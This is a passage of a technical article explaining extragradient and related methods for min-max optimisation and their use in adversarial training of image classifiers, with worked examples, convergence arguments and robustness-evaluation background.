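# Extragradient methods for min-max problems, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

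## Min-max problems, adversarial inputs and adversarial training

The extragradient method is an algorithm for min-max problems, in which one set of variables should minimize a function and another should maximize it. The method takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the point it reaches, and then applies that gradient from the original point. G. M. Korpelevich published it in 1976 to fix a problem with the simpler approach, in which each set of variables follows its own gradient and the two can cycle forever or diverge. Machine-learning researchers have since used it on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake data and a second tries to tell it from real data. They have also tried it on adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make the model fail.

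Adversarial training can be written as a min-max problem, which makes extragradient methods a natural choice to try. But neural networks violate most of the assumptions behind the theory, so whether a trial step helps has to be determined largely by experiment.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and assigns it one of $K$ labels. In a neural network the last layer produces $K$ real numbers $g_1(x), \dots, g_K(x)$, the logits, and the label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one:

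$$p_i = \frac{e^{g_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{g_j(x)}}.$$

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

The gradient of a function is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Gradient descent lowers the loss by stepping against it again and again,

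$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $\eta$ is the step size. Most training uses a random batch of examples for each step instead of the whole data set, which makes it stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, and a step along it changes a photograph in a way that increases the network's loss. Adversarial training combines this step with a step against the weight gradient, which changes the network to reduce its loss on a given photograph.

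### Two players and one function

A min-max problem has the form

$$\min_u \max_v f(u, v).$$

A min-max problem is also called a two-player zero-sum game, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, lists GANs and constrained minimisation as applications. In constrained minimisation, the second player sets the penalties for breaking the constraints.

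The standard notion of a solution is a saddle point, a pair $(u^*, v^*)$ such that for every $u$ and $v$

$$f(u^*, v) \le f(u^*, v^*) \le f(u, v^*).$$

The left-hand inequality means that the maximiser cannot do better by changing $v$ alone, and the right-hand one means the same for the minimiser and $u$. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (Wadia, Dandi and Jordan, 2023) describes a point that satisfies both as one that neither player has an incentive to leave.

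It helps to put both players into one vector $z = (u, v)$ and to define the game vector field

$$F(z) = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla_u f(u,v) \\ -\nabla_v f(u,v) \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because of the minus sign, each player improves its position by moving along $-F$. Without constraints, $F$ is zero at every saddle point. If $f$ is also convex in $u$ and concave in $v$ (roughly, a bowl for the minimiser and a dome for the maximiser), every zero of $F$ is a saddle point, so solving the game means finding a zero of $F$.

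Ordinary minimisation also looks for a zero of a vector field, but there the field is a gradient. As Wadia and colleagues point out, $F$ is not the gradient of an underlying function. For example, $f(u,v) = uv$ gives $F = (v, -u)$. If this were a gradient, the derivative of the first entry with respect to $v$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $u$, because mixed partial derivatives agree, but they are $1$ and $-1$. Since the two players are not following the gradient of a single function, the usual argument for gradient descent, that each small step lowers the function, does not apply.

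Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) ignores this difficulty. The minimiser steps down its gradient and the maximiser steps up its own. In the simultaneous version both use the current point:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \eta \nabla_u f(u_k, v_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \eta \nabla_v f(u_k, v_k),$$

or, more briefly, $z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(z_k)$. In the alternating version the maximiser waits for the minimiser's new position:

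$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \eta \nabla_u f(u_k, v_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \eta \nabla_v f(u_{k+1}, v_k).$$

On $f = uv$, starting from $(1,1)$ with step size $\eta = 0.1$, simultaneous and alternating GDA both move $u$ to 0.9. Simultaneous GDA moves $v$ to 1.10, and alternating GDA moves it to 1.09.

The choice between simultaneous and alternating updates affects both whether GDA diverges and how fast it converges. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, note that on this function simultaneous GDA diverges, while alternating GDA stays bounded but doesn't converge. For functions that are strongly convex in one variable and strongly concave in the other, they prove that alternating GDA needs fewer steps in the worst case. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*,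 extend the advantage to games with constraints, where each step ends with a projection back onto the allowed set. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players give every move some probability, the average of the alternating iterates converges to equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ steps. Their numerical worst-case analysis suggests that the rate for simultaneous GDA is only $1/\sqrt{T}$.

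### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an input changed within a small allowed range so that a classifier gets it wrong. People who train models also use the term more loosely, for any input an attack has altered to raise the loss, whether or not the predicted label changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after faint noise is added.

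The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's change $\delta$ to the input, measured in a chosen norm. The infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single number in the input. The 2-norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

Image files typically store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in the infinity norm therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value in the picture by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. This budget is common for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, and changing every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a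 2-norm of about 1.74. An attacker with that 2-norm budget could instead change three colour values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that no such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

An attacker who knows the weights looks for a $\delta$ within the budget that makes $L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step, $x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. Discarding the gradient's size is partly justified because the infinity norm limits the change to each colour value separately. If the loss were linear, the best attack would therefore change every value by the full $\epsilon$, however small the gradient there.

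Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one large step with several small ones. Despite the name it climbs, since it raises the loss.

1. **Random start.** Draw $x_0 = x + \zeta$, with each entry of $\zeta$ uniform between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. **Signed gradient step.** Compute $x_s + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_s, y))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. **Projection.** Clip every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the legal range for a pixel. The result is $x_{s+1}$. Return to line 2 until the steps run out.

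On the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the attack can change a colour value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. If the random start is 105, two upward steps give 107 and then 109, which the projection moves back to 108. If the original value is 3, the permitted range is 0 to 11, because colour values cannot be negative.

Implementations differ in small ways that can matter when comparing results. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found a uniform random start in one well-known code base and a Gaussian one in another. PGD also departs from textbook optimisation by using the sign of the gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that a signed step is a projected gradient step with a separate step size for each coordinate, set by the current gradient alone. It also shows that this choice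 of step sizes can fail to converge even on convex problems. Guarantees for the extragradient method assume steps along $F$, so they do not automatically apply to signed steps.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget. This figure is only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a harmful perturbation may exist even if the attack fails to find it. A weak attack can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

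Three attacks recur in the adversarial training literature. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. "CW" refers to Carlini and Wagner, and the label is a little misleading. Their original attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. As the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out, it minimises the squared size of the change plus a penalty based on the gap between logits. In adversarial training papers, "CW" often means ordinary PGD at a fixed budget with the cross-entropy loss replaced by

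$$\max_{i \ne y} g_i(x) - g_y(x),$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong class has a larger logit than the right one.

AutoAttack is the stricter test. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it because PGD alone kept giving flattering results. One cause is the fixed step size. Another is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is

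$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x g_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x g_i.$$

If the network is so confident that $p_y$ is almost one, the terms in the gradient are all close to zero, and rounding can make them exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to step in. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein found that almost all the gradient entries were zero in one published CIFAR-10 model, and that dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Any defence that changes the scale of the logits therefore needs testing with an attack other than cross-entropy PGD.

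AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. FAB searches for a minimal perturbation, and Square Attack queries the model without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

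AutoAttack still underlies the rankings on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, assembled sets of attacks that matched or beat it on most of the 13 defences they held out for testing. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10 under the 2-norm, changing $\epsilon$ moved 17 defences by at least five places. A gain of about a point at $\epsilon = 8/255$ is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another in general.

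### Adversarial training

The modern form of adversarial training goes back to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Earlier work had already trained networks on FGSM examples. Their contribution was to state the goal as a min-max problem and to attack the inner half of it seriously. For $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the objective is

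$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the average of the highest loss an attacker can cause on each training example within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

This problem is harder than the games above. The loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation, so there may be no saddle point, and it matters that the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights. It is also not obvious that a weight gradient computed at one perturbed image is useful, since the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which under smoothness conditions allows one to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss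 there. They acknowledged that the conditions fail for their networks, which are not differentiable everywhere, and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They defended the method empirically, by showing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The standard loop repeats the following for each batch:

1. Run several PGD steps on every input in the batch, against the current weights.
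2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed inputs, with the perturbations held fixed.
3. Take one SGD step on the weights, discard the perturbations, and move to the next batch.

PGD adversarial training resembles alternating GDA with several signed steps for the maximiser and one ordinary step for the minimiser, except that the maximiser starts afresh for each batch. It also needs more computation than ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, so each batch required eight gradient computations instead of one.

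Adversarial training greatly improved robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A normally trained network scored 99.2% on clean images but 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, while the adversarially trained network scored 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack tested with full access to its weights. CIFAR-10 was harder. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% under a 30-step CW attack. Increasing PGD from the seven steps used in training to 20 lowered accuracy by about four points.

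Two variants of adversarial training are often used as baselines. TRADES (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*) trains on clean inputs and adds a penalty for the largest difference an attacker can create between the clean and perturbed predictions. MART (Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*) emphasizes examples that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation.

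In *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023) still described the basic loop as the go-to approach. Their method, EDAC, keeps the loop and adds a step on the weights to counter robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test data as training goes on. A look-ahead can be added to the perturbation update, so that the attack takes its gradient at a trial image, or to the weight update, so that training takes its gradient at trial weights. Adding it to both at once most closely matches the extragradient method as Korpelevich wrote it.

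## How the extragradient step works

Simultaneous GDA diverges on the game $f(u,v) = uv$, which is simple enough to work through by hand. The game has only one saddle point, the origin, and its vector field is $F = (v, -u)$.

Start at $(1, 0)$ with step size 0.5. The gradient is 0 in $u$ and 1 in $v$, so simultaneous GDA leaves $u$ alone and raises $v$ to 0.5. The new point, $(1, 0.5)$, is farther from the origin than the old one. The extragradient method computes the same point but uses it only as a look-ahead point. There $F = (0.5, -1)$, and applying this from the original point gives

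$$(1, 0) - 0.5\,(0.5, -1) = (0.75,\ 0.5).$$

The distance to the origin falls from 1 to 0.90, whereas GDA increases it to 1.12. Both methods raise $v$ by the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from $u$. At $(1,0)$, changing $u$ does not lower the objective, so GDA leaves $u$ unchanged. The extragradient step uses the gradient at the look-ahead point, where $v$ is already positive and a smaller $u$ is better, so it reduces $u$.

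### The change in distance per step

The starting point doesn't matter here. From any $(u, v)$, GDA moves to $(u - \eta v,\ v + \eta u)$. When we square and add the two coordinates, the cross terms cancel:

$$(u - \eta v)^2 + (v + \eta u)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(u^2 + v^2).$$

Every GDA step therefore multiplies the squared distance to the solution by $1 + \eta^2$. A smaller $\eta$ slows the divergence but cannot stop it.

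For extragradient, the look-ahead point is $(u - \eta v,\ v + \eta u)$, and the update from $(u,v)$ is

$$u^+ = u - \eta(v + \eta u) = (1 - \eta^2)u - \eta v, \qquad v^+ = v + \eta(u - \eta v) = (1 - \eta^2)v + \eta u.$$

The cross terms cancel again, leaving the factor $(1 - \eta^2)^2 + \eta^2 = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. The factor is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1 and smallest at $\eta = 1/\sqrt{2}$, where each step removes a quarter of the squared distance.

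A third method, the proximal point method, uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

$$u^+ = u - \eta v^+, \qquad v^+ = v + \eta u^+.$$

Solving these two equations gives $u^+ = (u - \eta v)/(1 + \eta^2)$ and $v^+ = (v + \eta u)/(1 + \eta^2)$, so each step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by $1/(1 + \eta^2)$, which is less than 1 for every positive step size. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove all three factors in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. The table shows the squared distance over ten steps from $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$.

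| Step | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA | Extragradient | Proximal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.813 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 1.563 | 1.328 | 0.660 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 1.953 | 1.161 | 0.536 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 2.441 | 0.906 | 0.436 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 3.052 | 0.801 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| 6 | 3.815 | 0.946 | 0.288 | 0.262 |
| 7 | 4.768 | 1.204 | 0.234 | 0.210 |
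| 8 | 5.960 | 1.333 | 0.190 | 0.168 |
| 9 | 7.451 | 1.213 | 0.154 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 9.313 | 0.956 | 0.125 | 0.107 |

An extragradient step requires two gradient computations, twice as many as a GDA step, so a fair comparison would give GDA twenty steps. In this game, the extra steps only move GDA farther from the equilibrium.

Alternating GDA stays bounded because each step leaves $u^2 + v^2 - \eta uv$ unchanged, which for $\eta < 2$ keeps the points on an ellipse around the origin. With $\eta = 0.5$, their squared distance from the origin stays between 0.8 and 1.333. The average of all the points visited converges to the origin, as Gidel and colleagues show. Under simultaneous GDA, the average diverges along with the points.

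The same arithmetic applies to every unconstrained bilinear game $u^\top A v$. Gidel and colleagues use the singular value decomposition of $A$ to split the game into separate copies of $uv$, one for each singular value $\sigma$, each with an effective step size of $\sigma\eta$. The largest singular value limits the step size $\eta$, and the smallest then determines how long convergence takes. If the singular values are 1 and 0.1, the best step size for the first copy reduces the squared distance by 25% per step in that copy but by only 0.5% in the second.

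### The update for any game

For a general game vector field $F$, the extragradient method is

$$\tilde z_k = z_k - \eta F(z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(\tilde z_k),$$

where $\tilde z_k$ is the look-ahead point. The method discards $\tilde z_k$ once it has the gradient there.

Often the players may only choose from a restricted set $Z$, such as probabilities or perturbations within a budget. The projection $P_Z$ replaces a point outside $Z$ with the nearest point inside, and the method applies it after both steps:

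$$\tilde z_k = P_Z\big(z_k - \eta F(z_k)\big), \qquad z_{k+1} = P_Z\big(z_k - \eta F(\tilde z_k)\big).$$

Suppose the maximiser in the game $uv$ must keep $v$ between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. From $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.5$, the trial step to $(1, 0.5)$ projects back to $(1, 0.25)$. At that point $F = (0.25, -1)$, so the update from $(1, 0)$ reaches $(0.875, 0.5)$, which projects to $(0.875, 0.25)$. The minimiser moves half as far as it would without the constraint, because the projection halves the trial value of $v$.

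Korpelevich (1976) introduced the method in this form in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*. Her main applications were linear programming and matrix games, both of which reduce to bilinear saddle-point problems. She noted that, except in degenerate cases, the gradient method does not converge on these problems for any step size. Others had dealt with this by replacing the function with a more stable one that has the same saddle point, but she kept the original function and changed the step.

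Korpelevich credited the idea to earlier work by Boris Polyak on extrapolated "prices". In linear programming, the second player's variables act as prices on scarce resources, so a planner who uses extrapolated prices responds to where prices are heading. Korpelevich's convergence proof applies whether or not $F$ comes from a game, as long as $F$ is monotone, changes between any two points by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and the step size is below $1/L$. In the game $uv$, $L = 1$, so her condition gives the same limit $\eta < 1$ found above. Her formula for the best step size in bilinear games also gives $1/\sqrt{2}$.

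Korpelevich found that extragradient has no advantage over gradient descent for minimising a smooth convex function, and gradient descent converges with steps up to twice as long. For example, if $h(u) = u^2/2$, the gradient is $u$, so each step multiplies $u$ by $1 - \eta$ under gradient descent and by $1 - \eta + \eta^2$ under extragradient. With $\eta = 0.5$ these factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so an extragradient step makes half as much progress and needs two gradient computations instead of one.

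### Extragradient as an approximate implicit step

The proximal point method shrinks the distance in the $uv$ game at any step size, and extragradient nearly matches it when the step is small. The general proximal point update is

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta F(z_{k+1}).$$

The unknown $z_{k+1}$ appears on both sides, which makes this an implicit step. It is equivalent to solving a modified game in which each player pays a penalty for moving away from its current position:

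$$\min_u \max_v \; f(u,v) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|u - u_k\|^2 - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|v - v_k\|^2.$$

When $f$ is convex-concave, the penalties guarantee a unique solution. But finding it can take as much computation as many ordinary steps, so the method is mostly a theoretical benchmark.

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, show how extragradient approximates it. Let $J$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ at the current point $z$. Expanding each update in powers of the step size gives

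$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GDA:} \quad & z - \eta F(z) \\
\text{Extragradient:} \quad & z - \eta F(z) + \eta^2 J F(z) + O(\eta^3) \\
\text{Proximal point:} \quad & z - \eta F(z) + \eta^2 J F(z) + O(\eta^3)
\end{aligned}$$

where $O(\eta^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^3$. The extragradient line comes from writing $F(z - \eta F(z)) \approx F(z) - \eta J F(z)$ and multiplying by $-\eta$. The proximal point line has the same $\eta^2$ term because its end point is also $z - \eta F(z)$, up to an error of order $\eta^2$. GDA has no such term.

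In the game $uv$, the extra term $\eta^2 JF$ equals $-\eta^2(u, v)$, so an extragradient step is a GDA step plus a small move toward the origin. In the minimisation of $u^2/2$, the extra term is $+\eta^2 u$, which opposes the gradient step and so slows progress.

From $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, one step of the proximal point method goes to about $(0.9901, 0.0990)$, one of extragradient to $(0.99, 0.1)$ and one of GDA to $(1, 0.1)$. GDA lands about 0.01 away from the proximal point, while extragradient lands about 0.001 away from it.

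The approximation result holds for any sufficiently smooth $f$, convex-concave or not, but the convergence proofs of Mokhtari and colleagues cover only bilinear games and functions that are strongly convex in one variable and strongly concave in the other. In a general neural-network game, extragradient still resembles the proximal point method over one short step, but the proximal point method itself may not converge.

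One can also reach extragradient by trying to solve the implicit equation directly. Guess that the new point is $w = z_k$, then repeatedly replace $w$ with $z_k - \eta F(w)$. In the example with $\eta = 0.5$, the guesses are

$$(1, 0) \to (1, 0.5) \to (0.75, 0.5) \to (0.75, 0.375) \to (0.8125, 0.375) \to \cdots$$

and they approach the exact proximal point, $(0.8, 0.4)$. Each guess is half as far from it as the one before. The first replacement produces the look-ahead point and the second produces the extragradient update. Wadia and colleagues point out that further inner steps make the approximation more accurate, though each one costs another gradient.

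### Mirror-prox

In *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* (2004), Nemirovski started from this implicit equation and proved that two inner steps are enough to preserve the accuracy guarantee of the proximal point method, up to a constant, if the step size is at most $1/(\sqrt{2}L)$. With Euclidean distance his algorithm is Korpelevich's, as he noted, but he also allowed other ways of measuring distance. The resulting family of methods is known as mirror-prox.

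Choose a strongly convex function $\omega$ and define the distance-like quantity

$$V(z, z_k) = \omega(z) - \omega(z_k) - \langle \nabla\omega(z_k),\, z - z_k\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. $V$ measures how far $\omega$ rises above its tangent at $z_k$. The two steps of mirror-prox are

$$\tilde z_k = \arg\min_{z \in Z} \{\eta \langle F(z_k), z\rangle + V(z, z_k)\}, \qquad z_{k+1} = \arg\min_{z \in Z} \{\eta \langle F(\tilde z_k), z\rangle + V(z, z_k)\}.$$

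Each step moves against $F$, with a penalty on distance from $z_k$. With $\omega(z) = \tfrac12\|z\|^2$, $V$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the formulas reduce to the projected extragradient method.

The generalisation is most useful when a player chooses probabilities. With $\omega(p) = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$, each step multiplies $p_i$ by $e^{-\eta F_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a player gives two moves equal probability, and the first has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0. A step with $\eta = 0.5$ changes the probabilities to about 0.38 and 0.62. The probabilities stay positive, so no separate projection is necessary. Both mirror-prox steps reweight the original probabilities, but the second uses the losses at the look-ahead point.

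For matrix games, this choice gives Nemirovski an error bound that depends only on logarithms of the numbers of available moves. He tested it on random sparse games with up to 20,000 moves per player. His theory guaranteed a step size of about 0.125, but a simple rule that lengthened the step whenever possible produced steps averaging about 3 on the smallest games and about 400 on the largest. He cautioned that random games might be unusually easy. Still, a guaranteed step size has to work in the worst case, so it can be far smaller than a particular problem allows.

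### Rotation and the limit on the step size

If we make the steps of GDA ever smaller, its path approaches a smooth curve that satisfies

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -F(z).$$

In the game $uv$ this means $du/dt = -v$ and $dv/dt = u$. The squared distance $u^2 + v^2$ never changes, so the curve is a circle around the origin. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) compares this motion to a frictionless pendulum, which swings forever.

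GDA is the simplest numerical approximation of this curve, the forward Euler method. Each step follows the tangent for a time $\eta$, which leads outside the circle. With $\eta = 0.01$, one trip around the origin takes about 628 steps and increases the distance from it by about 3%. The proximal point method is the backward Euler method, which uses the direction at the end of the step and so lands inside the circle. Alternating GDA corresponds to leapfrog integration. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes that researchers use such schemes for planetary orbits and molecular dynamics, where an orbit should neither grow nor decay over a long simulation.

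Extragradient converges on $uv$ because its error relative to the exact curve points inward, toward the solution. Following the curve more accurately would not be enough, since the exact curve never reaches the solution. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) keeps terms that depend on the step size, because without them GDA and extragradient have the same limiting equation.

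Heun's method, a standard improvement on forward Euler, makes the contrast clear. It computes the same two gradients as extragradient but averages them:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \frac{\eta}{2}\big(F(z_k) + F(\tilde z_k)\big).$$

In the game $uv$, this multiplies the squared distance by $1 + \eta^4/4$. It follows the circle much more closely than GDA, so it drifts outward only slowly.

Most games have some friction as well as rotation, and GDA converges in them if the step is small enough. In the game $0.05u^2 + 10uv - 0.05v^2$, the squared terms create weak friction and the product term creates fast rotation. GDA converges only for step sizes below about 0.002, while extragradient remains stable up to about 0.1. Extragradient's limit depends mainly on how fast the game rotates.

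That limit follows from the formula for $uv$, where the new $u$ is $(1 - \eta^2)u - \eta v$. Beyond $\eta = 1$, the inward pull is so strong that it overshoots the origin. At $\eta = 1$, the method cycles through four points forever. Once the step exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, extragradient ends up farther from the origin than GDA does. At $\eta = 2$, for example, it goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(-3, 2)$, while GDA goes only to $(1, 2)$.

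This limit can matter in practice. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training: A Game Perspective*, trained networks to transfer what they learned from one kind of data to another, using an opposing network that tries to tell the two kinds apart. On handwritten digits, extragradient could not train with learning rates above 0.006, and it did worse than plain gradient descent even after a search over settings. Heun's method did better than both. This doesn't contradict the $uv$ example, because their analysis assumes training starts near an equilibrium that attracts the continuous curve, where following the curve accurately helps.

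Curvature in $F$ is another source of error. In *RAMPAGE*, Luo, Sahin and colleagues (2026) compare the gradient at the look-ahead point with the average of $F$ along a line from the current point through the look-ahead point and on for the same distance again. The two are equal if $F$ is linear. Otherwise, their difference grows with $\eta^2$ and with the second derivatives of $F$. Their alternative averages $F$ at two random points placed symmetrically on the line, and in their tests it allowed steps 6% to 26% larger. It also needs three gradients per step instead of two, so the larger steps alone would not make up for the extra computation.

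### What counts as an extragradient method

Many methods take a trial step of some kind, and authors use the name loosely. The versions of Korpelevich and Nemirovski have two properties in common, and a method should have both to count as extragradient:

1. It evaluates the same $F$ at the current point and at the look-ahead point.
2. It applies the look-ahead value of $F$ from the original point.

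The inward pull $\eta^2 JF$ depends on using the same $F$ for the trial step and the update. If the trial step follows some other vector field $G$, the extra term becomes $\eta^2 JG$, which could point in any direction. In the game $uv$, setting $G = -F$ makes the extra term point away from the origin. With $\eta = 0.5$, the squared distance from the origin then grows by 81% per step, compared with 25% for GDA. A method that uses different objectives for the two steps may still work well, but it needs a separate justification.

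It is just as important to apply the look-ahead gradient from the original point. Applying it from the look-ahead point would amount to two GDA steps, which lead from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.75, 1)$ instead of $(0.75, 0.5)$. Nesterov's momentum, a standard way to speed up minimisation, also continues from the look-ahead point, and Gidel and colleagues note that it does not converge for the objective $uv$.

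The distance can also be non-Euclidean, and the gradients can be noisy estimates. Zykina and Melenchuk (2010), in *A two-step extragradient method for variational inequalities*, take two trial steps before the real one and still prove convergence. Optimistic gradient methods are close relatives that save computation by reusing an old gradient for the trial step. The trial step can also differ in length from the update, within limits. If it is only half as long, the factor on $uv$ is again $1 + \eta^4/4$, and the method drifts outward, as Heun's method does.

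Taking a trial step for only one player is a more serious change, because it can prevent convergence. Suppose only the minimiser takes a trial step in the game $uv$, and both players then use the gradient at $(u - \eta v,\ v)$. The minimiser's gradient is still $v$, so it moves to $u - \eta v$, and the maximiser responds to that new value. This is alternating GDA, which circles the solution forever. If the other player is held fixed throughout, the method is extragradient on an ordinary minimisation or maximisation problem, where Korpelevich found no advantage over gradient steps.

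## When the extragradient method is guaranteed to converge

Korpelevich's convergence proof requires the game vector field $F$ to be monotone, meaning that for every pair of points

$$\langle F(z) - F(z'),\, z - z' \rangle \ge 0.$$

Her other condition is that $F$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. Every smooth convex-concave game has a monotone $F$. The game $uv$ is a borderline case, because the inner product that monotonicity requires to be nonnegative is always zero.

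### Why the distance to a solution falls

Let $z^*$ be a zero of $F$, $z$ the current point, $\tilde z = z - \eta F(z)$ the look-ahead point and $z^+ = z - \eta F(\tilde z)$ the new point. Expanding the square gives

$$\|z^+ - z^*\|^2 = \|z - z^*\|^2 - 2\eta\langle F(\tilde z),\, z - z^*\rangle + \eta^2\|F(\tilde z)\|^2.$$

Now write $z - z^*$ as $(\tilde z - z^*) + \eta F(z)$. Since $F(z^*) = 0$, monotonicity gives $\langle F(\tilde z), \tilde z - z^*\rangle \ge 0$, so dropping that term can only make the right-hand side larger. The rest rearranges to

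$$\|z^+ - z^*\|^2 \le \|z - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2\|F(z)\|^2 + \eta^2\|F(\tilde z) - F(z)\|^2.$$

The look-ahead point is $\eta\|F(z)\|$ away from $z$, so the last term is at most $\eta^4L^2\|F(z)\|^2$, and

$$\|z^+ - z^*\|^2 \le \|z - z^*\|^2 - \eta^2(1 - \eta^2L^2)\|F(z)\|^2.$$

If $\eta < 1/L$, each step brings the iterate closer to every solution until $F$ is zero. For the game $uv$, the inequality holds with equality and gives the factor $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ found earlier.

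The total reduction cannot exceed the squared starting distance $D^2$. After $T$ steps, at least one of the points visited must therefore satisfy

$$\|F(z)\|^2 \le \frac{D^2}{\eta^2(1 - \eta^2L^2)\,T}.$$

With $\eta = 1/(\sqrt2 L)$ the right-hand side is $4L^2D^2/T$. This bound does not identify the last point as the good one.

### The average and the last point

Nemirovski's 2004 guarantee concerns the average of the look-ahead points, and it measures error by the gap,

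$$\max_{v'} f(u, v') - \min_{u'} f(u', v),$$

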